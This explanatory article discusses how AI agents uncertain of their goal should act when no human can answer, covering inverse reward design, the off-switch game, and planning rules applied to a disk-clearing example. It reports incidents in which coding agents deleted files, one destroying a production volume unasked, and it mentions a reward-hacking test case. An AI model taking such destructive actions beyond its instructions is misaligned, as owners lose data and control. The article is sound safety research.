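# What an AI agent should do when the goal is unclear and no human can answer

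## The problem: several readings of the goal and nobody to ask

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about something people want. The programs that control robots and driverless cars are agents, and so are the language-model programs that now edit files and run commands on a user's computer. People rarely state an agent's goal completely. This usually does no harm, because the agent can ask or because every sensible reading of the goal leads to the same action. But sometimes several readings fit all the information the agent has, they call for different actions, and the person who could settle the matter is asleep or too slow to answer. The agent's fallback is what it does in this situation. Designing a good fallback is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it.

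### States, actions and rewards

Most of the research describes an agent with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The model contains a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also contains a reward function, which scores states or outcomes by how much people want them. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The model takes the reward function as given and includes nothing about where it comes from.

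In practice, a designer writes the reward function or a machine-learning model learns it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the common way of learning one, in which people choose between pairs of recorded behaviours, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the designer derives a reward from the network. Either way, the agent receives a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want and may differ from it.

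*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how a reward can differ from what its designer wants. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. To calculate the reward, she multiplies the number of cells the robot crosses of each kind of terrain by a weight for that terrain, then adds the results. Her maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect, and −100 and +1 produce identical behaviour in training. Her reward therefore includes no penalty for lava, and a robot that takes it literally drives straight in when it later meets some.

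A reward hypothesis is a reward function that the agent's evidence has not ruled out, and the posterior is the set of probabilities the agent gives to these hypotheses after seeing that evidence. The lava example is a dramatic case of a common problem. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) note in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that when an agent learns from demonstrations, infinitely many reward functions usually fit what it saw. More evidence of the same sort does not help much. After a thousand more maps of dirt and grass, the agent would be just as uncertain about the weight on lava.

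### An agent with a disk to clear by 06:00

Suppose the owner of a computer tells an agent to free disk space for a job that starts at 06:00, then goes to bed. Only some old folders are large enough to matter, and the instruction does not mention them. This leaves three readings of what the owner would want. The folders may be clutter (90% likely, by the agent's estimate), the owner may need them in the morning (8%), or they may hold the only copy of results the owner cares about (2%).

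The agent can delete the folders, archive them or leave them alone. Archiving moves them to slower storage, which frees the space, but the owner must then wait some hours to get them back. If the agent leaves them alone, the job runs out of space and fails. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| What the owner would want | Probability | Delete | Archive | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
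| The folders are clutter | 0.90 | 10 | 7 | −4 |
| The owner needs them in the morning | 0.08 | −20 | −6 | −4 |
| They are the only copy of some results | 0.02 | −60 | 7 | −4 |
| **Average, weighted by probability** | | **6.2** | **5.96** | **−4** |

The average score for deleting is 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−60) = 9 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 6.2. For archiving it is 6.3 − 0.48 + 0.14 = 5.96, so an agent that maximises its average score deletes the folders.

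On most nights nobody would complain, but over fifty such nights the agent would destroy somebody's only copy about once, for an average gain of 0.24 points over archiving. The choice also depends on probabilities that no agent could estimate precisely enough. A shift of less than half a percentage point from "clutter" to "only copy" would make archiving the better choice.

"Inverse Reward Design", the lava robot paper by Hadfield-Menell et al., points out in its appendix that planning for the average over many reward functions is the same as planning with one reward function, their mean. An agent that averages here therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain deleting is worth 6.2 and archiving 5.96, and nothing in its behaviour reflects its uncertainty about the three hypotheses.

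### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about wishes

An agent can be unsure what will happen, for instance whether the archive will finish copying before six, or unsure what people want to happen. Only the second kind of uncertainty is the subject here. Brown and colleagues make the same distinction between risk from chance in the world's transitions and risk from not knowing the reward, and they observe that methods built for one do not obviously carry over to the other.

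*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for uncertainty among the specifications that remain plausible when people have had too little time to write down what they want. The paper also applies the term to descriptions of the world, but it treats specification uncertainty as the only source of uncertainty about the reward. It assumes that a person with enough time could in principle specify their own preferences. This assumption is generous, because the owner of the disk may never have formed a view about the folders.

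Doubt about facts and doubt about the owner's wishes can be hard to separate. An agent can partly check whether a folder holds the only copy of something by searching the other drives. But most disks are full of files that exist nowhere else and that no one would miss, and a search can't show which of them the owner would mind losing. For a single decision, the expected value of each option is the same whether the agent treats the doubt as one about facts or about wishes. The distinction matters when the agent tries to resolve the doubt, because checking further can settle a question of fact, but learning what the owner wants requires asking them or at least finding evidence about them.

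*SafeCommit* (2026) addresses a closely related problem, in which an agent is unsure of remembered facts. Its controller lets the agent commit to an action only if the action is safe under every possibility the agent still retains. The same rule could apply to reward hypotheses. However, *SafeCommit* also uses probes to gather information, and these don't help an agent that has no facts left to look up and nobody to ask.

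### What makes the situation hard

Doubt about the goal is harmless when the same action is best under every reading. If the disk held only temporary files, the agent could delete them without knowing anything more about its owner. In the table, though, no action is best in every row. Deleting is best if the folders are clutter, and archiving is best if they are the only copy. Doing nothing is best if the owner needs them first thing in the morning, because a failed job (−4) is then slightly better than a morning spent waiting for the archive (−6).

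It also matters whether anyone can repair a mistake. Brown and colleagues contrast a driverless car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can be much less cautious. Two recent accidents with files, in a setting like that of the example, also show why this matters. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume with a single command, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The backups were on the same volume, the newest surviving restore point was months old, and the company could not fully recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's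 entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago came back from lunch to find that an agent had deleted his syllabus and a set of lecture notes. He recovered them from the file-storage service Dropbox. Neither agent had weighed several readings of its goal and picked the wrong one, and the law professor's files were deleted by accident. But both cases show that it is ordinary for an agent to run a destructive command while the owner is away, and that the location of the backups determined whether the files could be fully recovered.

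The lack of a reply matters more than it seems because the agent loses the benefit of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once, propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. The paper proves that if the human chooses rationally, proposing and waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or do harm. The gain over the next best choice is the action's benefit in the cases where it helps or its harm in the cases where it hurts, each weighted by probability, whichever is smaller.

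In the disk example, suppose the owner were awake and the agent proposed deleting the folders. The owner would agree if they were clutter and refuse otherwise, and after a refusal the agent would leave the disk alone. The average would then be 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−4) = 8.6, compared with 6.2 for deleting without asking. The gain equals the harm avoided, measured against doing nothing: 0.08 × 16 + 0.02 × 56 = 2.4.

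The proof depends on the human's response carrying information about whether the action is good. The same paper also considers a human who allows the action with some fixed probability, whether or not it is good. Waiting then never beats the better of acting and switching off. A sleeping owner is an extreme case, because the response is always the same. The owner will be silent until 06:00 whether the folders are clutter or the only copy of a year's work, and an agent that waits until then gets −4.

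This is why the missing human changes the problem. "The Off-Switch Game" cites a well-known result that an agent uncertain about its reward can simply use the average, but only if it cannot learn more about the reward. The paper's whole case for uncertain machines depends on the agent being able to learn more. When the owner is asleep and there is nothing else to learn from, an agent that merely maximises its average reward has no reason to be careful beyond the calculation that led it to delete.

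### The agent's four options

The agent can act on its best guess, which in the example means deleting the folders, whether "best guess" means the most probable reading or the highest average score. Or it can take a reversible action, one whose effects somebody can undo later without unacceptable effort or loss. Archiving is reversible, but if the owner needs the folders first thing, undoing it takes hours and the score is −6.

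The agent can wait, which means asking the owner a question and holding off until an answer arrives, or it can stop, which means abandoning the task. In the example, waiting and stopping both amount to doing nothing and score −4, because the owner will not wake before the job starts. If there were some chance that the owner would look at a phone at five, the two would score differently. Doing nothing is also a choice with consequences, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that suddenly freezes while carrying a heavy box.

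The formal models mostly leave out reversible actions. In the off-switch game, the robot can only do nothing, act immediately or defer to the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human communicate a preference first, but gives the robot the same three choices. Those choices are enough for a theory of when machines should submit to correction, but they omit the option most people would think of first when no human can answer, which is to take a step that can be undone.

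### Origins in the safety papers of 2016 and 2017

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, describes five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray cellphone. It could only occasionally ask people whether they had lost anything. Archiving the folders is equivalent to putting the cellphone aside.

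To discourage side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests giving an agent a probability distribution over reward functions in which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, though the agent then needs a baseline from which to count changes. Where a human checks risky actions, the paper names "finding appropriately safe actions to take while waiting for the oversight" as a key challenge. For unfamiliar inputs, it notes that asking may not be possible in time-critical situations, and it points to existing work on conservative policies that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet combined with methods for detecting such inputs. The paper presents all of this as a research agenda and tests none of it.

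The 2017 paper on the lava robot turned part of the agenda into an algorithm. The algorithm treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, infers which other rewards remain possible, and plans for the worst of them. In simulation, the robot mostly kept out of lava that its designer had forgotten to mention. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, and the paper acknowledges that it would, for example, walk past a giant pot of gold. The paper suggests that follow-up questions to the designer will be the key to doing better, but an agent can't ask them when its designer is unavailable.

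Building a fallback for that agent takes a series of decisions, each depending on the one before. The designer first works out which reward functions remain possible, then chooses a rule for planning across them, since averaging them led to deletion. If the reward comes from a learned model, the plan must stay within the range of situations the model was trained on, because its scores mean little outside that range. The designer then chooses a default, which is what the agent does when no plan looks good enough, and finally decides how long the agent should wait for an answer and what it should do in the meantime. These choices have to be made before anyone can ask what the fallback guarantees, whether current agents behave like it, and how much useful work it gives up.

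## Work out which reward functions remain possible

An agent needs a list of the possible readings of its goal, and a probability for each, before it can act cautiously across them. The disk example assumed three readings and their probabilities. Inverse reward design, the method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the lava robot, derives the readings and probabilities from a reward function that a designer has written. It treats that function as evidence only about the maps on which the designer tried it, so Alice's reward function equally supports a version that penalises lava and one that does not.

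### From a written reward to a posterior

The method describes each reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, and let w be a candidate for the weights she really wants. Let f(v) be the feature totals the robot collects on average in the training environment when it plans with v. Multiplying each total by its weight in w and adding the results gives w·f(v), which is how much she would like that behaviour if w were what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she writes v with probability

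P(v | w) = exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The parameter β stands for the designer's competence. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and her reward carries no information. As β grows, she almost always writes a reward that produces the best available behaviour in training. Z(w), the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(β w·f(v′)) over every reward v′ she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, where P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the designer wrote anything:

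P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

With the division by Z(w), a candidate gains support only if the written reward does well under it compared with the other rewards the designer could have written. Otherwise, a candidate that gives every possible behaviour a high score would look well supported whatever she wrote.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires planning with a different reward, and there may be infinitely many of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One takes a random sample of rewards, plans with each, and adds up the exponential terms for the sample. They include the candidate w in the sample because they found it helped. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) later used a plain average over the sample.

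The other approximation sums over routes instead of rewards. It adds up exp(w·φ) for every route the robot could take in training, where φ is the route's feature totals, and raises the result to the power β. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of inferring a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers what she wants from it.

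### Why a feature missing from training stays uncertain

A calculation with the disk example shows what the method can and can't learn. Suppose the owner set the agent up last month on a disk that held temporary files and logs, but no old folders. The owner chose between a reward for clearing only the temporary files and one for clearing the logs too, and wrote the first. The scores below show how much the owner would like each result, and the last column gives the likelihood of the reward the owner wrote, with β set to 0.1.

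| What the owner wants | Temporary files cleared | Logs cleared too | Likelihood of the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs | 10 | −10 | 0.88 |
| Clear the logs | 5 | 10 | 0.38 |

The first likelihood is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−1)) = 0.88. If the agent began with a 50% probability that the owner wants to keep the logs, that probability rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.38) = 70%.

The test disk had no old folders, so the scores in the table are the same whether old folders are clutter, things the owner needs in the morning, or the only copy of some results. The likelihood is the same in all three cases, so it cancels. For clutter, the posterior is (0.90 × 0.88) / (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.88) = 0.90, which equals the prior. Raising β to 1 moves the logs to 99% but leaves the folders at 90%, 8% and 2%.

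This result depends on a prior that treats the two wishes as independent. People who keep their logs may also tend to keep old results. If the prior reflected this, evidence about the logs would also change the agent's beliefs about the folders. An agent can't make this inference if its designer gives every feature a separate prior.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a set of grid maps where Alice's robot moves one cell at a time over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, comparing a robot that takes the written reward literally with robots that sample candidates from the posterior, using either approximation of Z(w), and plan for the worst candidate at each step.

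The side-effect version is Alice's original case. The robot has one feature for each terrain, including lava, and training doesn't determine the weight on lava. In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other, so a robot that takes its written reward literally may head straight for the lava if that reward relies on the second sensor. In both versions the researchers chose the written reward at random.

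The researchers then made the task more realistic by removing the terrain features. The robot instead observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-curve distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer has in mind +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In the "raw observations" condition, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers. In the "classifier features" condition, a classifier labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

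The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal one, both where lava was a side effect and where it imitated a target. The paper shows the shares in a bar chart without giving the percentages. The pattern was much the same with raw observations as with terrain features. Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier has no label for lava, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. The inference also has to use a linear reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour that depended on labels.

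The experiment shows that the method can protect against a terrain the designer forgot, but the evidence is limited. It measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers also changed the inference and the planning rule together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They had chosen the planning rule after a preliminary comparison on the same kind of map. No human designer took part in the experiment.

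### Ways the list can be wrong

The posterior covers only the hypotheses someone listed. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot concludes that she wants it closer to the table.

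In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that tracking uncertainty does not prevent this, because the usual methods compare hypotheses without checking whether any of them is right. They propose estimating β along with the reward. If a person's actions look like poor choices under every hypothesis, the estimate of β is low, which is a sign that something is missing from the list. They showed this on a robot arm, using demonstrations and physical corrections. But they acknowledge that the estimate can miss the problem, because a large set of hypotheses can explain a few actions fairly well even when the right one is missing. The robot then mistakes the poor fit for slight noise, and it may need much more human input before it can tell that no hypothesis fits.

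An agent working alone at night gets no more input, so it has to look for this warning before the human leaves. In the disk example, suppose a nightly program reads the old folders from their present location and fails if they move. None of the three readings accounts for this, so archiving would look as good as before, and nothing in the agent's evidence would suggest otherwise.

A related mistake is to assume that what people want is linear in the features, meaning that each feature adds to the score separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no set of weights on the three colours would represent what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the true reward includes hundreds of interactions between features but the inference assumes there are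 none. The posterior became narrow, yet the agent planned badly in new environments. This is worse than being uncertain, because a cautious planning rule relies on the agent's uncertainty and can't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

The parameter β accounts for designers' random mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic ones. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who has the switches mixed up. The paper uses this example to prove that sometimes no single reward function gives the desired result both in the world as the human imagines it and in the real world, and concludes that this rules out inverse reward design. The example does not seem to support such a strong conclusion. A reward for pressing a particular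 switch would fail, but a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both worlds, since the agent knows which switch leads there.

The objection is stronger when people reward an action because they are wrong about its effects. An owner who believes that deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month might write a reward that treats deletion as harmless. The agent would then infer that the owner does not care about the files, and a higher β would make the agent more certain of this. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring which states the person expects the agent to reach or avoid, and then asking about those states.

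The agent can also be wrong about what else the human could have chosen. This affects Z(w), which sums over all the rewards the designer could have written. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that such errors are usually harmful, some much more than others. In the most extreme case, the robot thinks the human chose the option that is worst under the true reward, so its estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what the human wants.

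The prior can also cause problems, especially for features that never appeared in training, because the agent has no other information about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a map on which an agent is unsure of the reward for one tile. The prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that plans with the posterior mean expects 8.0 from crossing the tile and 5.2 from going round, so it crosses. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations values crossing at 2.7, so it goes round. The subtraction lowers the value of crossing by 5.3 points, which is more than the 2.8-point difference between the routes. If the posterior were half as wide, the reduction would be about 2.65 points and the cautious agent would also cross.

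A prior can also limit how bad the agent believes an outcome can be. Mindermann and colleagues drew all their candidate weights between −9 and 9, so no candidate could penalise anything with a weight below −9. In the disk example, suppose the prior allowed no score below −20. Losing the only copy would then count as −20 instead of −60, and the average for deleting would rise from 6.2 to 9 − 1.6 − 0.4 = 7.0. The agent would be more willing to delete because its designer had not allowed for a worse loss.

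### Asking questions before the agent works alone

Asking the designer for more information while she is still available can shorten the list of possible reward functions. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of one that works in all of them, and multiply the likelihoods to get a single posterior. In their main studies, on grid maps and with a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments they had not seen. But the researchers showed the grid-map participants which route the robot should take, so those participants did not have to work out what they themselves wanted. The robot then planned with the posterior mean, which ignores the remaining uncertainty.

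Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to choose between a few candidate rewards. In their example, Alice will pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until her agent picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop, without noticing that the reward leaves out overnight flights. Later the agent buys her a cheap overnight flight. Their method would first ask her to choose between a reward that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her answer shows how she weighs price against flying overnight. The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, roughly how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. In simulation, even randomly chosen small questions did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers.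 But if a feature never appears in training, the method can't learn its weight.

Some researchers therefore choose new environments as well as new questions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the agent proposes the driving situation that should be most informative, and the designer writes a reward for it. He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts and a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. Rewards designed this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on situations chosen at random or only for their difficulty. The designer can also add a feature later, and the agent then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier rewards. But the proposals come from a set of development environments, and He and Dragan warn that the car may still fail in unexpected ways if deployment is drastically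 different.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an agent that keeps asking questions after deployment. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch once it is full, and plans cautiously in the meantime. On a 12-by-12 grid where each batch introduced new features, it needed about 40 updates to reach the best performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the agent was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's results varied about half as much as those of a planner that used the average. In the main experiments, though, caution also led to much lower reward during this period, and Liampas describes "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays where it is safe.

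In Liampas's experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered every question. A human would have to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch. And when a new feature first appears, the agent has not yet asked about it. An agent that finds the old folders after its owner has gone to bed is in the same position.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) give the agent a limited budget for questions and account for some kinds of feedback taking more effort or being less likely to get a reply. They assume that any reply is immediate and accurate. The agent starts by marking every action as free of side effects and changes this only as feedback arrives. When the budget runs out, a classifier trained on the answers labels everything else. In simulation, this usually reduced side effects at least as well as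 the alternatives. But starting from the assumption that actions are safe is risky for an agent that will later be on its own, because an unfamiliar feature counts as harmless unless the feedback suggests otherwise. Inverse reward design leaves such a feature uncertain.

A given number of answers can narrow down the possible rewards only so far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that a proxy reward can't contain more information about what people want than the designer supplied. Mindermann and colleagues usually worked with a million candidate rewards. Singling out one takes about 20 bits, and a choice among five options gives at most 2.3 bits, so the designer must answer at least nine questions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that for realistic preferences and a very capable agent, the amount of information needed would be impractically large. That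 argument concerns an agent that pursues a fixed reward as hard as it can, so it doesn't show that a cautious agent needs as much.

When the questions end, the agent has a posterior that won't change until somebody answers again. Features that never came up are as uncertain as they were at the start, and hypotheses missing from the list still have a probability of zero. Which reward functions remain possible also depends on how the agent chose its questions. Suppose the agent has time for one question before the owner goes to bed. It can ask whether the owner needs the folders in the morning or whether they are the only copy of something the owner cares about. The first question has an expected information gain of 0.40 bits and the second only 0.14, so an agent that maximises information asks about the morning. If the owner says no, the agent deletes the folders, and there is still a 2% chance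 that it destroys the only copy. The first question leads to an average score of 7.48 and the second to 7.54. The second question is less informative but slightly better on average, and it also removes the chance of losing 60 points.

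## Choose a rule for planning across the possible rewards

Once the owner has gone to bed, the agent has three reward hypotheses, a probability for each, and no prospect of learning more before 06:00. It still needs a planning rule, a procedure for choosing one action from the list of hypotheses. Researchers have proposed several, and in the disk example they lead to different actions even with the same scores and probabilities.

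| Rule | Delete | Archive | Do nothing | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.2 | 5.96 | −4 | Delete |
| Highest score in the worst case | −60 | −6 | −4 | Do nothing |
| Lowest maximum regret | 67 | 3 | 14 | Archive |
| Highest average over the worst 10% of cases | −28 | −3.4 | −4 | Archive |
| Highest average over the worst 5% of cases | −36 | −6 | −4 | Do nothing |
| Half the overall average, half the worst 10% | −10.9 | 1.28 | −4 | Archive |

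### Why averaging brings no caution

A short calculation shows why averaging over the hypotheses amounts to planning with their mean. Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i, and let Rᵢ(τ) be the total reward that hypothesis i assigns to a course of events τ. A plan π makes some courses of events likely and others unlikely, and E_π is the average over them. The plan's average score is then

Σᵢ pᵢ E_π[Rᵢ(τ)] = E_π[Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(τ)] = E_π[R̄(τ)]

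where R̄ is the probability-weighted mean of the reward functions. The first step only changes the order of the additions. The agent can do this because its plan has no effect on which hypothesis is right, and because no news about the hypotheses arrives while it acts.

Averaging the possible scores ignores how widely they vary. Suppose a robot thinks a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. The mean is 0, so a robot that averages will cross lava as readily as ground it knows is worth 0.

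Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, recommends averaging, provided the scores already reflect how much each outcome matters. If −60 is a fair measure of losing the only copy, a rule that adds further caution counts the loss twice. But this argument relies on accurate scores as well as accurate probabilities. A score of −73 instead of −60 would make archiving better than deleting, and no agent could work out from what its owner has told it which number is right. The other rules in the table give up some average score to protect against such errors, or against a single loss that later gains can't make up for.

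### Worst-case planning

Worst-case planning, or maximin, gives each plan the score it would get under its least favourable hypothesis, then picks the plan with the highest of these scores:

max over π of minᵢ v(π, Rᵢ)

Here v(π, Rᵢ) is the plan's expected total reward under hypothesis i. The worst-case value is −60 for deleting, −6 for archiving and −4 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing and the job fails.

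The rule needs no probabilities, which helps a designer who has no good basis for a prior. It also guarantees that the agent scores at least −4 if the right hypothesis is on the list. When only the reward is uncertain, the rule takes little computation. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, needed only a pair of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

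In the example, the guarantee rules out a plan that would probably do much better than doing nothing. Archiving is 2 points worse than doing nothing if the owner needs the folders in the morning and 11 points better otherwise, but only the 2-point loss affects the rule's choice. The agent would still do nothing if the chance that the owner needs the folders fell from 8% to one in a million. Brown and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. A longer list of hypotheses can make the agent even more cautious, because an extra hypothesis can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it.

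The rule may not work at all if there is no limit on how low the rewards can go. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which an agent has watched an expert in one environment and must act in another. For every policy, some reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour make the policy's score arbitrarily low. All policies are then equally bad in the worst case, so the rule can't choose between them. The designer has to set bounds on the rewards, and those bounds then help determine what the agent does.

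### Minimax regret

A plan's regret under a hypothesis is how much worse it scores than the best plan for that hypothesis. The minimax-regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, each regret is the best score in the row minus the action's score.

| What the owner would want | Delete | Archive | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folders are clutter | 0 | 3 | 14 |
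| The owner needs them in the morning | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| They are the only copy of some results | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| **Largest regret** | **67** | **3** | **14** |

The agent archives the folders. Doing nothing has the best worst-case score, but it gives up 14 points if the folders are clutter, and this rule counts that loss. Regan and Boutilier see an advantage in how the rule penalises a plan under a hypothesis only if another plan would have done better under the same hypothesis, so an unavoidable low score doesn't count against it. The guarantee is now that, whichever hypothesis is right, no other action would have scored more than 3 points higher than archiving.

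Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They compared it with worst-case planning on 20 small random decision problems in which the agent could ask about the reward of particular states and actions. The regret-based plans came much closer to the best plan for the true reward. On a simulated problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based method needed to ask about 12% of the possible state-action pairs, compared with just over 68% for a worst-case method. Part of the advantage came from asking better questions, which doesn't help an agent when no human can answer.

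The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Regan and Boutilier's exact method needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, so it is feasible only for small problems. Their approximation had an average error well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) speeds up the search by first finding the policies that are best under at least one possible reward. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) reports the same difficulty for decisions in general, because the sets of possible decisions and preferences are complex.

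A deeper objection from decision theorists is that an option the agent would never take can change its choice. Suppose the agent could also move the folders to the owner's laptop. This scores 9 if the owner needs them in the morning, and −10 otherwise because it fills the laptop needlessly. Its largest regret is 20, so the agent rejects it. But adding it raises the best score in the "morning" row to 9, which raises the regret of archiving in that row from 2 to 15. Doing nothing still has a largest regret of 14, so the agent switches from archiving to doing nothing. Averages and worst-case scores don't have this problem, since each option's score depends on that option alone.

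The rule can also give a surprising result if the agent may choose its action at random. Deleting the folders with probability 3/70 and archiving them otherwise reduces the largest expected regret from 3 to about 2.87. Few owners would accept a 4% chance of deletion to reduce regret by 0.13 points. A designer who wants a predictable fallback should not let the rule randomise.

### Averaging over the worst cases

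Maximin and minimax regret both ignore probabilities. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, uses them but looks only at the bad end of the distribution. It is a plan's average score over a chosen worst share of cases. For deleting, the worst 10% of cases consist of the 2% where the folders are the only copy and the 8% where the owner needs them in the morning:

(0.02 × (−60) + 0.08 × (−20)) / 0.10 = −28

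For archiving, the worst 10% of cases are the 8% that score −6 and another 2% that score 7, which average −3.4. Doing nothing always scores −4, so the agent archives. Over the worst 5% of cases, archiving averages −6, doing nothing −4 and the remaining option −36, so the agent does nothing.

CVaR improves on value at risk, a simpler measure that gives only the score at the edge of the worst share. At the 5% level, value at risk for deleting is −20, and it would stay at −20 even if losing the only copy scored −6,000. Brown and colleagues reject value at risk for this reason and because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently for large problems.

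There is a trap in the definition of CVaR when the list of hypotheses is short. Textbooks often define it as the average of all scores at or below the value at risk. For deleting, the value at risk at the 10% level is 10, which is the highest score it can get, so this definition averages every case and gives 6.2. For archiving it gives 5.96. An agent with this definition in its code would delete the folders while appearing to be cautious. Brown and colleagues use a definition that works for any distribution:

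CVaR_α = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

Here X is the plan's score, and α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of cases, which some papers write as α = 0.1. With σ = 10, the formula gives 10 − (0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 70) / 0.1 = −28 for deleting, as expected.

CVaR is also a restrained form of worst-case planning. It equals a plan's expected score after an adversary has shifted the probabilities against the plan within a limit. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to deal with errors in an agent's model of the world, and the equivalence also holds for reward hypotheses. At the 10% level, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most ten. If the plan is to delete, the adversary raises "only copy" from 2% to 20% and "morning" from 8% to 80%, which again gives −12 − 16 = −28. In maximin, the adversary has no such limit and can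 put all the probability on the worst row.

*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example of what an agent gains by planning for bad outcomes. The uncertainty in the paper is about how the world behaves rather than the reward, and its rule uses a low quantile, like value at risk. The agent can take a safe action with a modest return or a risky one that usually has a high return but sometimes fails badly. The policy with the best average return takes the risky action, and its regret is zero if the action succeeds and very large if it fails. The cautious policy takes the safe action, so it will probably have some regret, but its regret can't be large.

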